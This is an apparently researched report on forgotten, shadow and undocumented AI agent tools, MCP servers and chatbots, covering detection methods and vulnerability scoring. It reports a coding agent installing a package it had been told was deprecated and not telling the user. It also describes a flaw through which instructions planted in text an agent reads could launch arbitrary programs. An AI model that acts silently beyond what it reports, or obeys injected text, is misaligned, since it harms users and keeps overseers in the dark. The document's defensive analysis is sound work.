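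The study doesn't measure how often this happens, because it has no data on installed copies. The researchers could still download the old releases, so other people presumably can too. But they also found that old versions often failed because their dependencies had changed, so some forgotten tools will stop working without anyone removing them.

The study also tested how changes to tools affect agents. Adding or modifying tools severely impaired the agents' performance, while removing redundant tools or settings had a negligible effect on their existing tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to delete idle tools, but the changes were simulated, and the instructions for removing a tool called for moving its essential functions into another. Deleting a tool without moving those functions might cause more trouble.

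Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests for three months on 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" responses, which they trace to compatibility problems as the software changed.

Such an error message means that something at the address still responds. A server may reject a test request because its format is wrong, yet still run its tools for a caller who uses the right format. The fall to 52.0% is therefore good evidence that agents lose access to their tools, but much weaker evidence that the tools no longer exist.

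## Records of what agents install and what sits unused

Source code and registries show which tools are available, but researchers need records from the machines and accounts where agents work to learn which ones people install. Outsiders can rarely see these records. Two security companies have published figures from such records. Glow studied retired tool servers that coding agents install, and Token Security studied chatbots that nobody uses.

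### Coding agents that install archived servers

A developer who tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" leaves the agent to choose the package. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that Glow's research arm, Glow Labs, reviewed transcripts of real sessions and found agents installing deprecated MCP servers. Glow Labs calls this pattern MCPhantom and found it in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude chat, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

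In the GitHub case, the agent chose an older server that Anthropic had written as an example instead of the one GitHub maintains. The older server is one of 14 in an archive that also includes servers for Slack, PostgreSQL and Google Drive. In the archive's README, the Model Context Protocol project warns that "no security updates or bug fixes will be provided" and links to the maintained servers. But an agent that already has a package's name can install the package without opening the README.

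The model probably learned the name while the server was current. Qi and colleagues had already shown in experiments that models often produce the same tool names from memory. In separate tests of coding agents, Tencent (2026) found that models tend to introduce "ghost versions", its term for outdated software components that appear often in their training data.

Here, agents are installing software after its owner has withdrawn it, whereas retired software normally loses users as they move to something newer. The tools on such a server resemble tool 6 in the earlier example, which is retired but still in use. They are also shadow operations if the developer's employer has no record of them.

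Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the archived reference servers. The most serious is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. The server apparently did not check that the program it started was a browser, so instructions planted in text the agent reads could make the server start any program and run an attacker's commands. The user had approved only web browsing, but the agent's software allowed the launch under that permission. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws when Zorz's article appeared on 3 November.

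The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, replying that they had archived the Puppeteer server in May 2025 and would not release a fix from that repository. This is consistent with Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its reference servers, which describes them as educational examples and does not accept vulnerability reports about them. The maintainers had given fair warning, but people who run the Puppeteer server are worse off than users of the deprecated WebSocket transport, which received a patch.

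The maintainers offered to consider marking the package as deprecated on npm. Users would then see a warning but could still install the package. An agent may ignore the warning. Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, described a session in which an agent checked npm and received the message "This package is deprecated." According to Cohen, "It installed the package anyway and never told the user." This was a single session, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

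Cohen thinks the makers of agent software could refuse deprecated servers, including those already installed, but every maker would have to do so. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. Cohen thinks only a repair by the package owners would protect people who keep using the servers, but the maintainers have ruled that out for the archived repository. Security companies could also step in before a package runs. According to SecurityWeek, Glow sells control over what software runs on employees' computers, so it has an interest in that option.

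### What the 98% and the 17.3 million measure

Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. According to Zorz, the model apparently supplied the server's name from its training data in 98% of those sessions, and users had requested the old package themselves in the other 2%. Because the sample excluded all other sessions, the 98% does not measure how often agents choose deprecated servers.

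Two invented companies show the difference:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which an agent sets up a server | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with a deprecated server | 100 | 5,000 |
| Of these, name came from training data | 98 | 4,900 |
| Share of sessions with a deprecated server | 98% | 98% |
| Share of all sessions | 1% | 49% |

Company A has a minor nuisance and Company B has a serious problem, but Glow Labs' figure fits both equally well.

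The 98% is also partly an inference. A transcript records what the user typed and what the agent looked up, but not where inside the model a name came from. Training data is the most plausible source when no other appears, and Tencent's tests support this. Zorz does not give the number of sessions. A rounded split of 98 to 2 requires at least about 40 sessions, and in a sample that small, the 2% would be a single session. The sample also mixes installations with suggestions, which a user can turn down.

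The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, or roughly 250,000 a week over about 16 months. For comparison, *We Scored the Top 50 MCP npm Packages on Supply Chain Risk* reports a combined 3.2 million downloads a week for the two most popular MCP server packages. Five of the deprecated packages are among npm's 100 most downloaded MCP packages.

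Download counts don't measure how many servers are running. An automated test that installs a package every hour on a fresh machine would produce almost 12,000 downloads in 16 months without anyone using the server for real work, while a single download can supply a server that runs for a year. The total also includes downloads by people who chose the package themselves, perhaps before its owner archived it. The total is good evidence that archiving the servers did not end demand for them, but it does not show how much of that demand comes from agents.

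### Why ordinary inventories missed the servers

Many of these servers start through npx, a command that downloads a package from npm and runs it in one step. The Model Context Protocol project still recommends npx for its current TypeScript reference servers. It advises users to specify an exact version and update it when a security fix comes out, but archived servers will not receive such fixes.

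Running a server this way leaves little for a company's usual security products to find. Zorz lists several that stayed quiet:

| Product | What it examines | Why it missed the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scanner | The file where a project lists the packages it uses | npx runs a server without adding it to that file |
| Known-flaw check | CVE numbers | The four flaws have none |
| Software inventory | Installed applications | The server never registers as an application |
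| Endpoint monitoring | Suspicious activity on the computer | A trusted program installing a public package looks routine |

Unlike the others, endpoint monitoring could observe the event, but nothing about the event called for an alarm. The flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes had a CVE number and a fixed version, so a scanner could identify which version to install. For the Puppeteer server, even a perfect scanner could only recommend removal.

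The agent's own settings are a better place to look, because a host application needs a record of which servers to start. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that each agent running on an employee's computer has, on average, more than ten configuration files in various folders. Searching for 14 package names is easy on one computer, but doing it on every computer in a company requires knowing where each agent product keeps its files.

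Token Security also classes 64.9% of the MCP servers it found as official. That label might be falsely reassuring, because it is based on who published a server and not on whether anyone still maintains it. The archived reference servers could easily count as official because they came from the protocol's own project.

### Chatbots that nobody has used

Token Security reports that nobody has ever used 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" it found, although "their access remains active". It defines an agentic chatbot as a chat assistant that a user has connected to an organisation's systems or data, such as a custom GPT, a Microsoft Copilot agent or a Claude Project. Staff can build one without writing code or involving the security team.

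A chatbot that staff can open but have never used is a dormant operation. Unlike a 90-day limit, Token Security's test excludes a chatbot that somebody tried once two years ago and includes one that was built yesterday and not yet used. The report does not define "use", so it is unclear whether a creator's first test message would disqualify a chatbot. It also gives no sample size or dates. The data come from the company's customers, who may have more agents than other organisations or worry about them more.

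The 65.4% figure covers only agentic chatbots, not all AI agents. In the same report, 68.6% of the agents in customers' environments are local agents, which run on employees' computers. If both percentages cover the same customers, agentic chatbots make up at most 31.4% of all agents, and unused chatbots make up at most about a fifth (31.4% × 65.4%).

The word "access" is ambiguous too. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, it means that the unused chatbots "still hold live access credentials". But in *The Agentic Pulse*, the sentence just before the figure is about inactive chatbots that employees can still open. Some chatbots also work only from uploaded files and may hold no credentials. The 65.4% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of agentic chatbots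 that are unused and still hold a working credential.

### Why a live credential matters

Apelblat compares unused chatbots to orphaned service accounts, which software once used and nobody now owns. The comparison explains why an unused agent can be more dangerous than an unused tool.

A forgotten tool that deletes customer records adds little risk if it works only with the caller's own credentials, because an attacker would already need permission to delete the records.

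In one of Token Security's examples, a sales manager builds a chatbot, gives it an administrator's key to the company's Salesforce account and shares it with the whole sales team. A colleague can then ask the chatbot for records they could not open themselves, which makes the chatbot a confused deputy. Someone who steals the key can also bypass the chatbot and send requests straight to Salesforce. Those requests leave the chatbot's usage record at zero, so a defender who monitors only the chatbot will not see them.

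Deleting the chatbot closes the first route but may leave the second open, because a copied key works until someone cancels it at Salesforce. An unused key is safer to cancel than one a team depends on.

Token Security reports that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, and that 41% of the chatbots with access to external tools can both read and write. It also found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots are open to the whole organisation. The share that are both unused and open to everyone could be much smaller than the 19% obtained by multiplying 28.8% by the 65.4% that are unused, because people probably share the chatbots they find useful more widely than the ones they abandon.

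Agents and tools differ in degree, because some tool servers also act with a powerful credential of their own, as in Huang and colleagues' Slack example. The important difference is whether the credential belongs to the caller or to the software.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

There seem to be no published independent counts of idle tools, agents or permissions in ordinary workplaces. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice*, a study of how people use the protocol, began with the admission that "we don't have a clear idea of the shape of the MCP ecosystem today". Most of the usage evidence comes from companies that sell security products to address the problem, partly because usage logs are private and security vendors see their customers' logs in the course of their work. These vendors choose which figures to publish, and outsiders can't check them.

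In January 2026, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. The association's analysts interpreted the 418 responses, but Token Security paid for the project and helped write the questions. The figure does not show how many unknown agents each enterprise had or whether anyone was using them. Most respondents also reported strong visibility into their agents, which suggests that confidence in an inventory is poor evidence that it is complete.

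Academic researchers have counted agents' tool calls in controlled tests. In *CodeCompass* (2026), a coding agent had an MCP tool that mapped how the parts of a program depend on one another, and its instructions told it to call the tool before editing any file. The agent never called the tool in 51 of 88 trials (58%), so an installed tool can evidently go unused even when the agent is told to use it.

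The results varied greatly with the type of task:

| Type of task | Trials in which the agent used the tool |
|---|---|
| Semantic | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| Structural | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Hidden dependencies | 31 of 31 (100%) |

A defender who observed only the structural tasks would have recorded 30 trials without a call and might have removed the tool as unused, but the agent used it every time on the tasks with hidden dependencies. A usage record therefore depends on what work people did during the recording period, which is a separate problem from choosing how long to wait before calling a tool idle.

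Heavy use does not show that an agent needs a tool, either. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each tool call helped an agent with its task. In 25 runs with the default tools, GPT-5.3-Codex made 204 calls, of which 82 (40%) were useful. In a variant called "grafana", it made 87 calls, of which 58 (67%) were useful. The paper concluded that two of the MCP tools were redundant for the task. A search for idle tools based only on call counts would miss a redundant tool that agents still call often.

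## Tests of methods for finding these operations

A usage record covers only the tools that someone thought to monitor. To find the others, a defender can compare network traffic with a specification, send test requests to a server, read its source code or search employees' computers. Researchers published evaluations of all four approaches in 2026. Three used ordinary web APIs, and one used AI agents on a Windows laptop.

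### Comparing traffic with a specification

API security products such as Wallarm's compare live traffic with a specification. The method has four steps:

1. Record the requests that reach the software, often at a gateway that several applications share.
2. Discard requests that are not API calls, such as those for images and style sheets.
3. Merge requests that differ only in an identifier. Requests for item 123 and item 456 become one operation that looks up an item.
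4. Subtract the operations in the specification. Any that remain are shadow operations.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which addresses to merge. A program that merges too few will treat every customer number as a new undocumented endpoint, while one that merges too many may treat the word "export" at the end of an address as another item number and classify an undocumented export function as a documented lookup.

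In *APISENSOR*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a program that does the filtering and merging. It splits each address into parts and puts a wildcard in place of any part that takes many different values. It then divides each resulting group further if the requests in it seem to do different things, judging by features such as the number of parameters and the size of the data sent.

The researchers tested APISENSOR on six open-source web applications, including the file-storage service Nextcloud and the agent platform Dify. They clicked through each application in a browser, captured more than 10,000 requests, and spent 32 person-hours labelling 199 endpoints by hand. On average, 95.92% of the endpoints that APISENSOR reported were real, and it found 94.36% of the labelled ones. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 94.91%. LogCluster, an older log-analysis program,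 had a higher F1 on two of the six applications, although the paper says APISENSOR had the best F1 on all six.

When the researchers mixed the traffic of all six applications, as a shared gateway would, APISENSOR's F1 fell to 91.06%. It found 84.85% of the endpoints, and 98.25% of its reports were correct. LogNgram, another older method, found 98.48%, but only 68.18% of its reports were correct. The test had about 200 endpoints, so these percentages mean that APISENSOR missed 30 and falsely reported 3, while LogNgram missed 3 and falsely reported about 90. APISENSOR has the higher F1, but someone looking for shadow operations might reasonably prefer LogNgram, because an analyst can dismiss a false lead in a few minutes, while a missed endpoint stays open.

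These scores measure how well a program recovers endpoints from traffic, but not how well it spots undocumented ones, because the researchers did not score the step of subtracting documented endpoints from the recovered ones. The researchers also treated health checks, performance metrics and development channels as noise. They deliberately added such requests to the traffic and left them out of the correct answers. That makes sense for documenting an application's main functions, but a program that discards these requests would hide a forgotten diagnostic endpoint that a security team might want to know about.

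Merging is much easier for agent tools, because a `tools/call` request names the tool. A defender can compare the names in the traffic with those on the approved list. The exception is a tool like `kubectl_generic`, which accepts free-form commands and so puts many actions under one name. Calls to a server on the user's own machine never pass through a gateway.

The main limitation of this method is that it can find only operations that have already received a call. In the example with thirteen tools, comparing traffic with the documentation finds tool 10 but misses tools 11 and 12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for endpoints that depend on rare conditions or particular user roles.

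Wallarm can miss retired operations in the same way. It looks for zombies among endpoints that were removed from the specification but still appear in traffic. If the owner of tool 9 deletes it from the documentation and nobody calls it, Wallarm will not classify it as a shadow, an orphan or a zombie, although the server would still run it. Wallarm also searches only the hosts that the customer selects, so it will not find endpoints on a forgotten host. It sends only one notification for each new shadow or zombie, even if later comparisons find it again, so the alert is easy to miss.

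### The undocumented endpoints in Dify

Dify is a platform for building applications and workflows around language models. During their tests, Yang and colleagues noticed endpoints that appeared repeatedly in its traffic but were missing from its official API reference. One managed an application's API keys, another returned the runs of a workflow, and others handled information about datasets.

The researchers reported the gaps to the Dify project. A core collaborator acknowledged that the reference no longer matched the software, for legacy reasons and because Dify was changing quickly. The maintainers said they were working to make the reference the single source of truth.

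The endpoints are shadow operations for a company that runs Dify and whose only record of the platform's operations is the official reference. They resemble tool 10, since Dify's own web console calls them in ordinary use and switching them off would break the console. The paper does not give their number or report that any lacked an access check. The finding is good evidence that documentation of a popular agent platform can omit important functions, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have misused the endpoints.

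Yang and colleagues present this kind of discovery partly as a way to help agents use functions that the documentation omits. A defender may want to keep agents from using them, because if a company gives its agent every endpoint recovered from traffic, the agent can call operations that nobody has reviewed.

### Calling what the specification leaves out

A tester can also send requests that the specification does not mention and see how the server responds. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026), in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, added such a check to EvoMaster, an open-source program that tests web APIs with large numbers of generated requests. They call the check "hidden accessible", and it works as follows:

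1. For each address in the specification, EvoMaster asks the server which methods it accepts there. HTTP has a standard request for this question.
2. It compares the reply with the methods that the specification declares.
3. It calls each undeclared method without any parameters or data.
4. It reads the status code, the number with which a server reports the outcome of a request. Codes 403 (forbidden), 405 (method not allowed) and 501 (not implemented) count as proper refusals. EvoMaster flags anything else.

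In all ten runs, the check found a hidden endpoint that the researchers had planted in a small example API. It then raised 21 flags on four of eight deliberately vulnerable APIs used for learning about security, and 96 flags on 12 of 36 APIs from a collection that researchers use to compare testing tools. The collection ranges from small examples to large government systems and includes WebGoat, one of the eight vulnerable APIs.

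A flag does not prove that a hidden endpoint exists. The researchers examined two of the 12 APIs by hand, bibliothek and blogapi, and found no hidden endpoints in either. The servers had reported that they accepted methods they did not support, then rejected the calls with an unexpected status code. EvoMaster raised 33 of its 96 flags on these two APIs, including 26 on bibliothek, whose specification has only eight endpoints. About a third of the flags were therefore false alarms for anyone looking for shadow operations, and the true share could be much higher because the paper describes no manual check of the other ten APIs. Sahin and colleagues still count these cases as serious faults in how the servers use HTTP, which seems fair.

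Changing the rule would not easily fix this. Ignoring code 404, meaning "not found", would have removed the false alarms for bibliothek, whose server refused with that code. But it could also hide working endpoints, which return 404 when a caller asks for a record that doesn't exist. The rule on 403 also misses some real cases, because EvoMaster skips an undeclared method that exists but refuses this particular caller, even though a different caller might get through.

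The check tries only undeclared methods at declared addresses, so it would miss an endpoint whose address is absent from the specification. The study's other eight checks, most of which look for access control faults, also start from the specification and would miss it.

Guessing the names of agent tools is harder than guessing HTTP methods. HTTP has only a handful of common methods and a standard way to ask which ones an address accepts. The nearest equivalent in MCP is `tools/list`, which by definition leaves out unlisted tools, so the tester has to supply the names, and there are more than 200 billion possible names of eight lower-case letters.

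A sensible tester would combine common verbs and nouns instead. Fifty verbs and 200 nouns make 10,000 names, which would take about 17 minutes to try at ten per second. A language model could put the most likely names first. But finding nothing would prove little, because few word lists would include a name like `kubectl_generic`.

Defenders can take names from old tool lists, manuals and earlier releases, which are better sources than guesses. Trying the names in the mcp-server-kubernetes README would have exposed the flaw in that server. In the example, trying every documented name would show that tool 9 still runs and tool 13 does not, but it would reveal nothing about tools 10 to 12.

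Probing is also risky because a successful test runs the operation, so testing a hidden tool that deletes records may delete some. Some of the vulnerable APIs in the EvoMaster study let the program change the login details of its own test accounts, and it could then no longer log in. Sahin and colleagues think this may explain some of the faults it missed. Testing a copy of the system is safer than testing the one in use.

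### Reading the code and checking it against a running copy

Testers who can read the source code don't have to guess operation names. *OASIS* (Mazhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that writes a specification from the code and then corrects it by sending requests to a running copy of the service. The program needs the source code, a copy of the service that the tester can risk damaging, and usually a login account.

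OASIS first searches the code for places where developers register routes, each of which is a method and an address. A language model lists the routes in each file. A simpler pattern search counts them separately, and the model tries again if its list is shorter than that count.

An agent then sends up to 25 requests for each group of related routes and notes where the replies differ from the draft. It may delete only records it created. Finally, OASIS uses the replies to repair the draft.

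The researchers tested it on 30 open-source web services with 2,213 registered routes. It found an average of 98.9% of each service's routes, for about one cent per route. Nearly all of these came from reading the code, since the draft already contained 99.0% before the agent sent its requests. Probing mainly added detail about responses, raising the share of response fields in the specification from 73.8% to 98.0%. That detail helps programmers use the service but doesn't reveal more operations.

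The 98.9% figure gives a service with six routes as much weight as one with hundreds. OASIS did worst on NodeBB, a forum program with 523 routes, where it found 86.6% and missed about 70. If every route counts equally, the published figures imply that it missed about 4% of routes across all 30 services.

The most relevant result for shadow operations concerns CTFd, a platform for running security competitions. CTFd's specification omitted 79 of its 215 registered routes (37%), and OASIS documented 74 or 75 of those in each run. The specification covers only addresses that begin with one prefix, so the omissions may be deliberate. The omitted routes are still shadow operations for a defender who has no other record of them.

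Mazhar and colleagues also compared details in the developers' specifications with the behaviour of the running services. Their test program agreed with the specifications on 6,899 points and disagreed on 117. A person who checked the disagreements found the specification wrong in 107. The specifications were thus seldom wrong about what they covered, and omissions like CTFd's seem to be the larger problem.

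A program's own registry of routes can be incomplete, so a defender who exports it from the running program may still miss some. OASIS reported an average of 97 routes per run that were not in the services' registries, and the study counted these as invented. However, a person checked 26 of those from NodeBB and found that 22 were real routes missing from its registry.

Probing can also remove a real operation from the record. Sahin and colleagues point out that the HTTP standard allows a server to answer "not found" to hide something from a caller who lacks permission. OASIS deletes routes that its test account apparently cannot reach, so it might delete a hidden administrative function that is visible in the code. The draft from the code may therefore be the safer list for a security inventory.

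Reading code has other limits. OASIS skips third-party libraries, so it could miss an operation added by an installed package. The code must also match the running version, since an older release may contain operations that the current one has dropped. And code doesn't show whether anyone uses an operation.

A generated specification also records what the software does, whether or not it should. If a security team saves the output of OASIS as its approved list, every shadow operation in that output will count as documented, and the next comparison will not flag it. The team has to compare the new list with its old one and review the differences before saving the new one.

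The OASIS study did not include agent tools. Its approach should transfer to them fairly well, because MCP servers also register their tools in recognisable ways, and earlier studies have extracted tens of thousands of tool declarations from public code.

### Searching employees' computers

A defender can read a server's code or watch its traffic only after learning that the server exists. If a coding agent starts a server on an employee's laptop, the company may not know about it. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built and tested Agent Detector, an open-source program that searches Windows computers for AI agents the company has not approved.

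Agents are hard to recognise by behaviour alone. Both an agent and an ordinary script that installs software keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis call two such programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in the service they contact. A detector that ignores which service they contact has to flag both or neither.

Agent Detector therefore looks at identity first. Once an hour it reads the computer's running programs, network connections, installed software and settings files, and compares them with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. If a program is connected to a known model service and has started a command shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It also recognises MCP servers by the command that started them. It treats the company's list of approved tools as the specification and reports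 anything not on it.

For the test, the researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real model services with an invalid key and mostly ran harmless commands. They also prepared nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins of the agents. They ran everything five times on one laptop and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. These are the results in the majority of runs:

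| Method | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, script interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |

Both behaviour-only rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. It also found a standalone MCP server in every run, which is encouraging because usual company security products can easily miss such servers.

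The perfect score probably overstates how well the detector would do elsewhere. Canale and Soulis corrected it twice after seeing its mistakes on the same test, first when it flagged a harmless workload and then when it missed four agents. The test was also small. The detector raised no false alarms in nine workloads, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as a third. Each scan also ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was freshest.

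In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary not in the catalogue, an agent that had stopped before the scan, and an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. The detector reads only the settings in the user's profile, so it would also miss an MCP server that is not running and appears only in a project's settings.

Detection depended heavily on timing. One agent contacted its model every ten seconds and then closed the connection. The researchers scanned it 40 times at random moments and detected it 15 times (38%). Four independent scans while the agent was working would have an 85% chance of detecting it at least once, but scans at regular intervals may not be independent. In five runs with administrator rights, the detector missed the agent every time because the scans kept falling at the wrong point in its cycle. Scanning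 at random times would avoid this.

An agent that keeps one connection open can be even harder to detect. Some model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so for these Agent Detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recent name lookups. In the tests, those records expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss them.

Agent Detector finds agents and tool servers, but it does not list the individual tools on a server. In the example, a company might use it to discover that an unapproved server is running on someone's laptop. The company would still need another method to learn about tools 9 to 12.

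### How long a silence has to last

Tool 7 still accepts calls and tool 13 no longer exists, but traffic alone can't distinguish them. Calling both tools or reading the code shows which one exists. Neither method shows whether anyone still needs tool 7, so people usually infer that from how long it has gone without a call.

If calls arrive at random, with an average of m days between them, the chance that a tool in real use receives none in T days is:

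> P(no calls) = e^(−T/m)

For a tool that people call about once every 90 days, this gives:

| Observation period | Chance of seeing no calls |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% |
| 90 days | 37% |
| 180 days | 14% |
| 270 days | 5% |
| 365 days | 2% |

If a company had 100 such tools, about 37 of them would receive no calls in any 90-day period, although people use all of them. It would be correct to call those tools dormant during that period, but switching them off would disrupt the people who rely on them.

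Under the formula, the chance of seeing no calls falls to 5% when the period is three times the average gap between calls. So 90 days without a call is good evidence only that people don't use the tool more than about once a month, and 30 days without a call is good evidence only that they don't use it more than about once every ten days.

The share of silent tools (those that receive no calls) that are safe to remove depends on how many tools were already abandoned. Suppose half of a company's rarely used tools are abandoned and people call each of the others about once every 90 days. Of the tools that are silent for 90 days, about 27% would still be in use. After 270 days, this would fall to about 5%.

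Real calls are often less random than this, which can make them easier to miss. A 90-day period chosen at random has only a 25% chance of including a job that runs once a year. Calls may also come in bursts. If people use a tool five times in one afternoon and then not again for an average of 450 days, it still averages one call every 90 days, but the chance of a 90-day period with no calls rises from 37% to 82%.

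Products and researchers use different time thresholds. Canale and Soulis count a tool as recently used if it ran within the last 30 days, while ServiceNow waits more than 90 days before flagging an agent as dormant. F5 and Wallarm give no number of days in their definitions.

It makes more sense to set an inactivity threshold for each tool based on its expected use than to apply one threshold to every tool. If software normally calls a tool every hour, even a week without calls is unusual. The threshold should be about three times the average gap between calls for irregular use, and at least one full cycle for scheduled work. If nobody knows how often a tool should run, a long period without calls is a reason to ask its owner.

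Software can also look active when nobody is using it. On the workstation in the Agent Detector study, background services belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex ran whether or not anyone was using the applications, and the detector labelled them active. Similarly, if a security team calls tool 7 to see whether it still runs, the recorded call means the tool no longer looks dormant, unless the team excludes its own requests.

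### What each method can find

The table applies the methods to the thirteen tools, except the dead entry and those in good order. It assumes the defender can see all the server's traffic and has the running version's code.

| Category | Comparing traffic with a specification | Calling operations by name | Reading code | Searching computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, in use (10) | finds it | only with the right name | finds it | may find the server |
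| Shadow, dormant (11, 12) | misses it | only with the right name | finds it, but not that it is dormant | may find the server |
| Documented, dormant (7, 8) | shows no calls | shows that it runs | shows that the function exists | may find the server |
| Retired, in use (6) | finds it if the record shows the retirement | shows that it runs | shows that the function exists | may find the server |
| Retired, dormant (9) | shows no calls while it is documented | shows that it runs | shows that the function exists | may find the server |

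Reading the code is the only method that finds tools 11 and 12 without a lucky guess, but it cannot show that they are dormant. A defender who combined the methods would learn much more. The code lists all twelve tools, and removing the documented ones leaves tools 10, 11 and 12. Traffic shows that people use tool 10, and test calls on a copy of the server show which tools it will run for a given caller. Even combined, the methods don't identify tools 6 and 9 as retired, because retirement is the owner's decision and a defender needs a written record of it.

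None of the four evaluations tested the methods together on agent tools. OASIS comes closest to combining them, since it reads code and sends requests, but Mazhar and colleagues tested it only on web services. Canale and Soulis worked with agents but did not examine individual tools. A company therefore can't use OASIS's 98.9% or any of the other scores to predict how many hidden tools it would find on its own MCP servers.

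## How such operations are ranked and closed

A thorough search can turn up a hundred operations when the security team has time to close only five that week. Neither idleness nor a missing record is a good guide to which five, because a tool that nobody has called for two years may be harmless and the finance team may use an undocumented one every morning.

### Six questions about an operation

Six facts about an operation settle most of its expected harm, the product of three probabilities and the damage:

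| Question | What it affects | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it? | chance of a harmful call | anyone on the internet | one program on one machine |
| Does the agent also read untrusted text? | chance of a harmful call | reads customers' email | reads only internal tables |
| Does the server check each call? | chance that the call runs | no check | checks the person and the action |
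| Does anyone own it? | chance that nobody notices | the owner has left | a named person gets the alerts |
| What can it change or read? | damage | deletes orders, reads payroll | reads public data |
| Whose credentials does it use? | damage | its own administrator key | the caller's own |

The answers describe chances that multiply, so one very good answer about reach or call-time authorization can outweigh several bad ones. Scoring each answer and adding up the points would therefore be a mistake. With six answers worth up to 10 points each, a payroll tool on a machine with no network connection could get 50 points out of 60 and rank near the top, although hardly anyone can call it.

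Exposure to untrusted text depends on the agent rather than the tool. If two agents share a delete tool and only one of them reads email from strangers, closing the tool is more urgent on that agent, and removing it from that agent may be enough for now.

tianpan.co's *The Dead Tool Nobody Can Remove From the Registry* argues that misuse of an unowned tool does the same damage as misuse of an owned one but may go undetected indefinitely. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* similarly argues that an organisation cannot limit how far damage spreads if it doesn't know which agent holds which credential or who can shut the agent down.

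### Reading a severity score

Published severity scores answer some of these questions. Most come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a short list of answers, called a vector, into a number from 0 to 10. For CVE-2026-46519, the flaw that let callers run hidden tools on mcp-server-kubernetes, the database OSV gives a vector in version 3.1 of the system. It consists of eight answers, each with a short code:

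| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: the attacker can work over a network |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low, with no special conditions to arrange |
| PR:L | Privileges required: low, such as an ordinary client's access |
| UI:N | User interaction: none, so nobody has to be tricked |
| S:U | Scope: unchanged, so the damage stays under the same security authority |
| C:H, I:H, A:H | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |

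The formula turns the first four answers into an exploitability score of 2.84 and the last three into an impact score of 5.87. It rounds the sum, 8.71, up to 8.8.

One letter can make a large difference. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a public record of the ServiceNow flaw, includes a version 3.1 vector that differs from the Kubernetes one only in requiring no privileges. That raises the score to 9.8. (ServiceNow's own figure of 9.3 uses version 4.0 of the system.)

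The published CVSS score of 8.8 is the same for every operator. CVSS lets operators adjust the score for their own deployments, but each has to do so itself. For example, an operator running a Kubernetes server with a read-only account could set the integrity and availability losses to none, which lowers the score to 6.5.

### SSVC and the decision to act

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions, and the GCVE record shows the ones it gave for the ServiceNow flaw on 14 January 2026:

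- **Exploitation: none.** CISA knew of no attacks and no public proof of concept.
- **Automatable: yes.** An attacker could write a program to attack many targets.
- **Technical impact: total.** A successful attack gives full control of the affected software.

An organisation combines these factors with its own judgment of how much it depends on the software, then chooses a response ranging from routine tracking to immediate action. Two companies with the same flaw can therefore reasonably decide differently.

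The exploitation answer can go out of date. The same record includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which forecasts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 8 November 2026 the estimate was 53%, higher than for almost 99% of scored flaws, while CISA's answer from January was still "none". Both can be right, because CISA's answer covers only known attacks, but a team that read only that answer would probably wait longer than it should.

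### Operations without a CVE number

These public ratings don't cover most shadow operations, because CVE numbers are for flaws in identifiable products. The ServiceNow record names two applications and the affected versions of each, so customers can check whether they have them. Nobody will publish a record for a delete tool that a bank's own developers wrote and forgot, because no other organization uses it and needs a warning.

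Many idle operations have no software flaw to record. An unused agent with an administrator's key may work exactly as its maker intended. The problem is that the company left it switched on, not that a software version has a defect.

A team can still rank a forgotten tool itself, either by writing a CVSS vector for it or by answering SSVC's three questions, using its own logs as evidence of exploitation. But the team has to find the tool first, and a public feed of CVE scores won't help with that.

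### Scoring agents

OWASP has built a scheme that adds the features of agents to CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version of this Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to 19 March. The assessor gives ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The score then comes from two formulas:

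> uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten values ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

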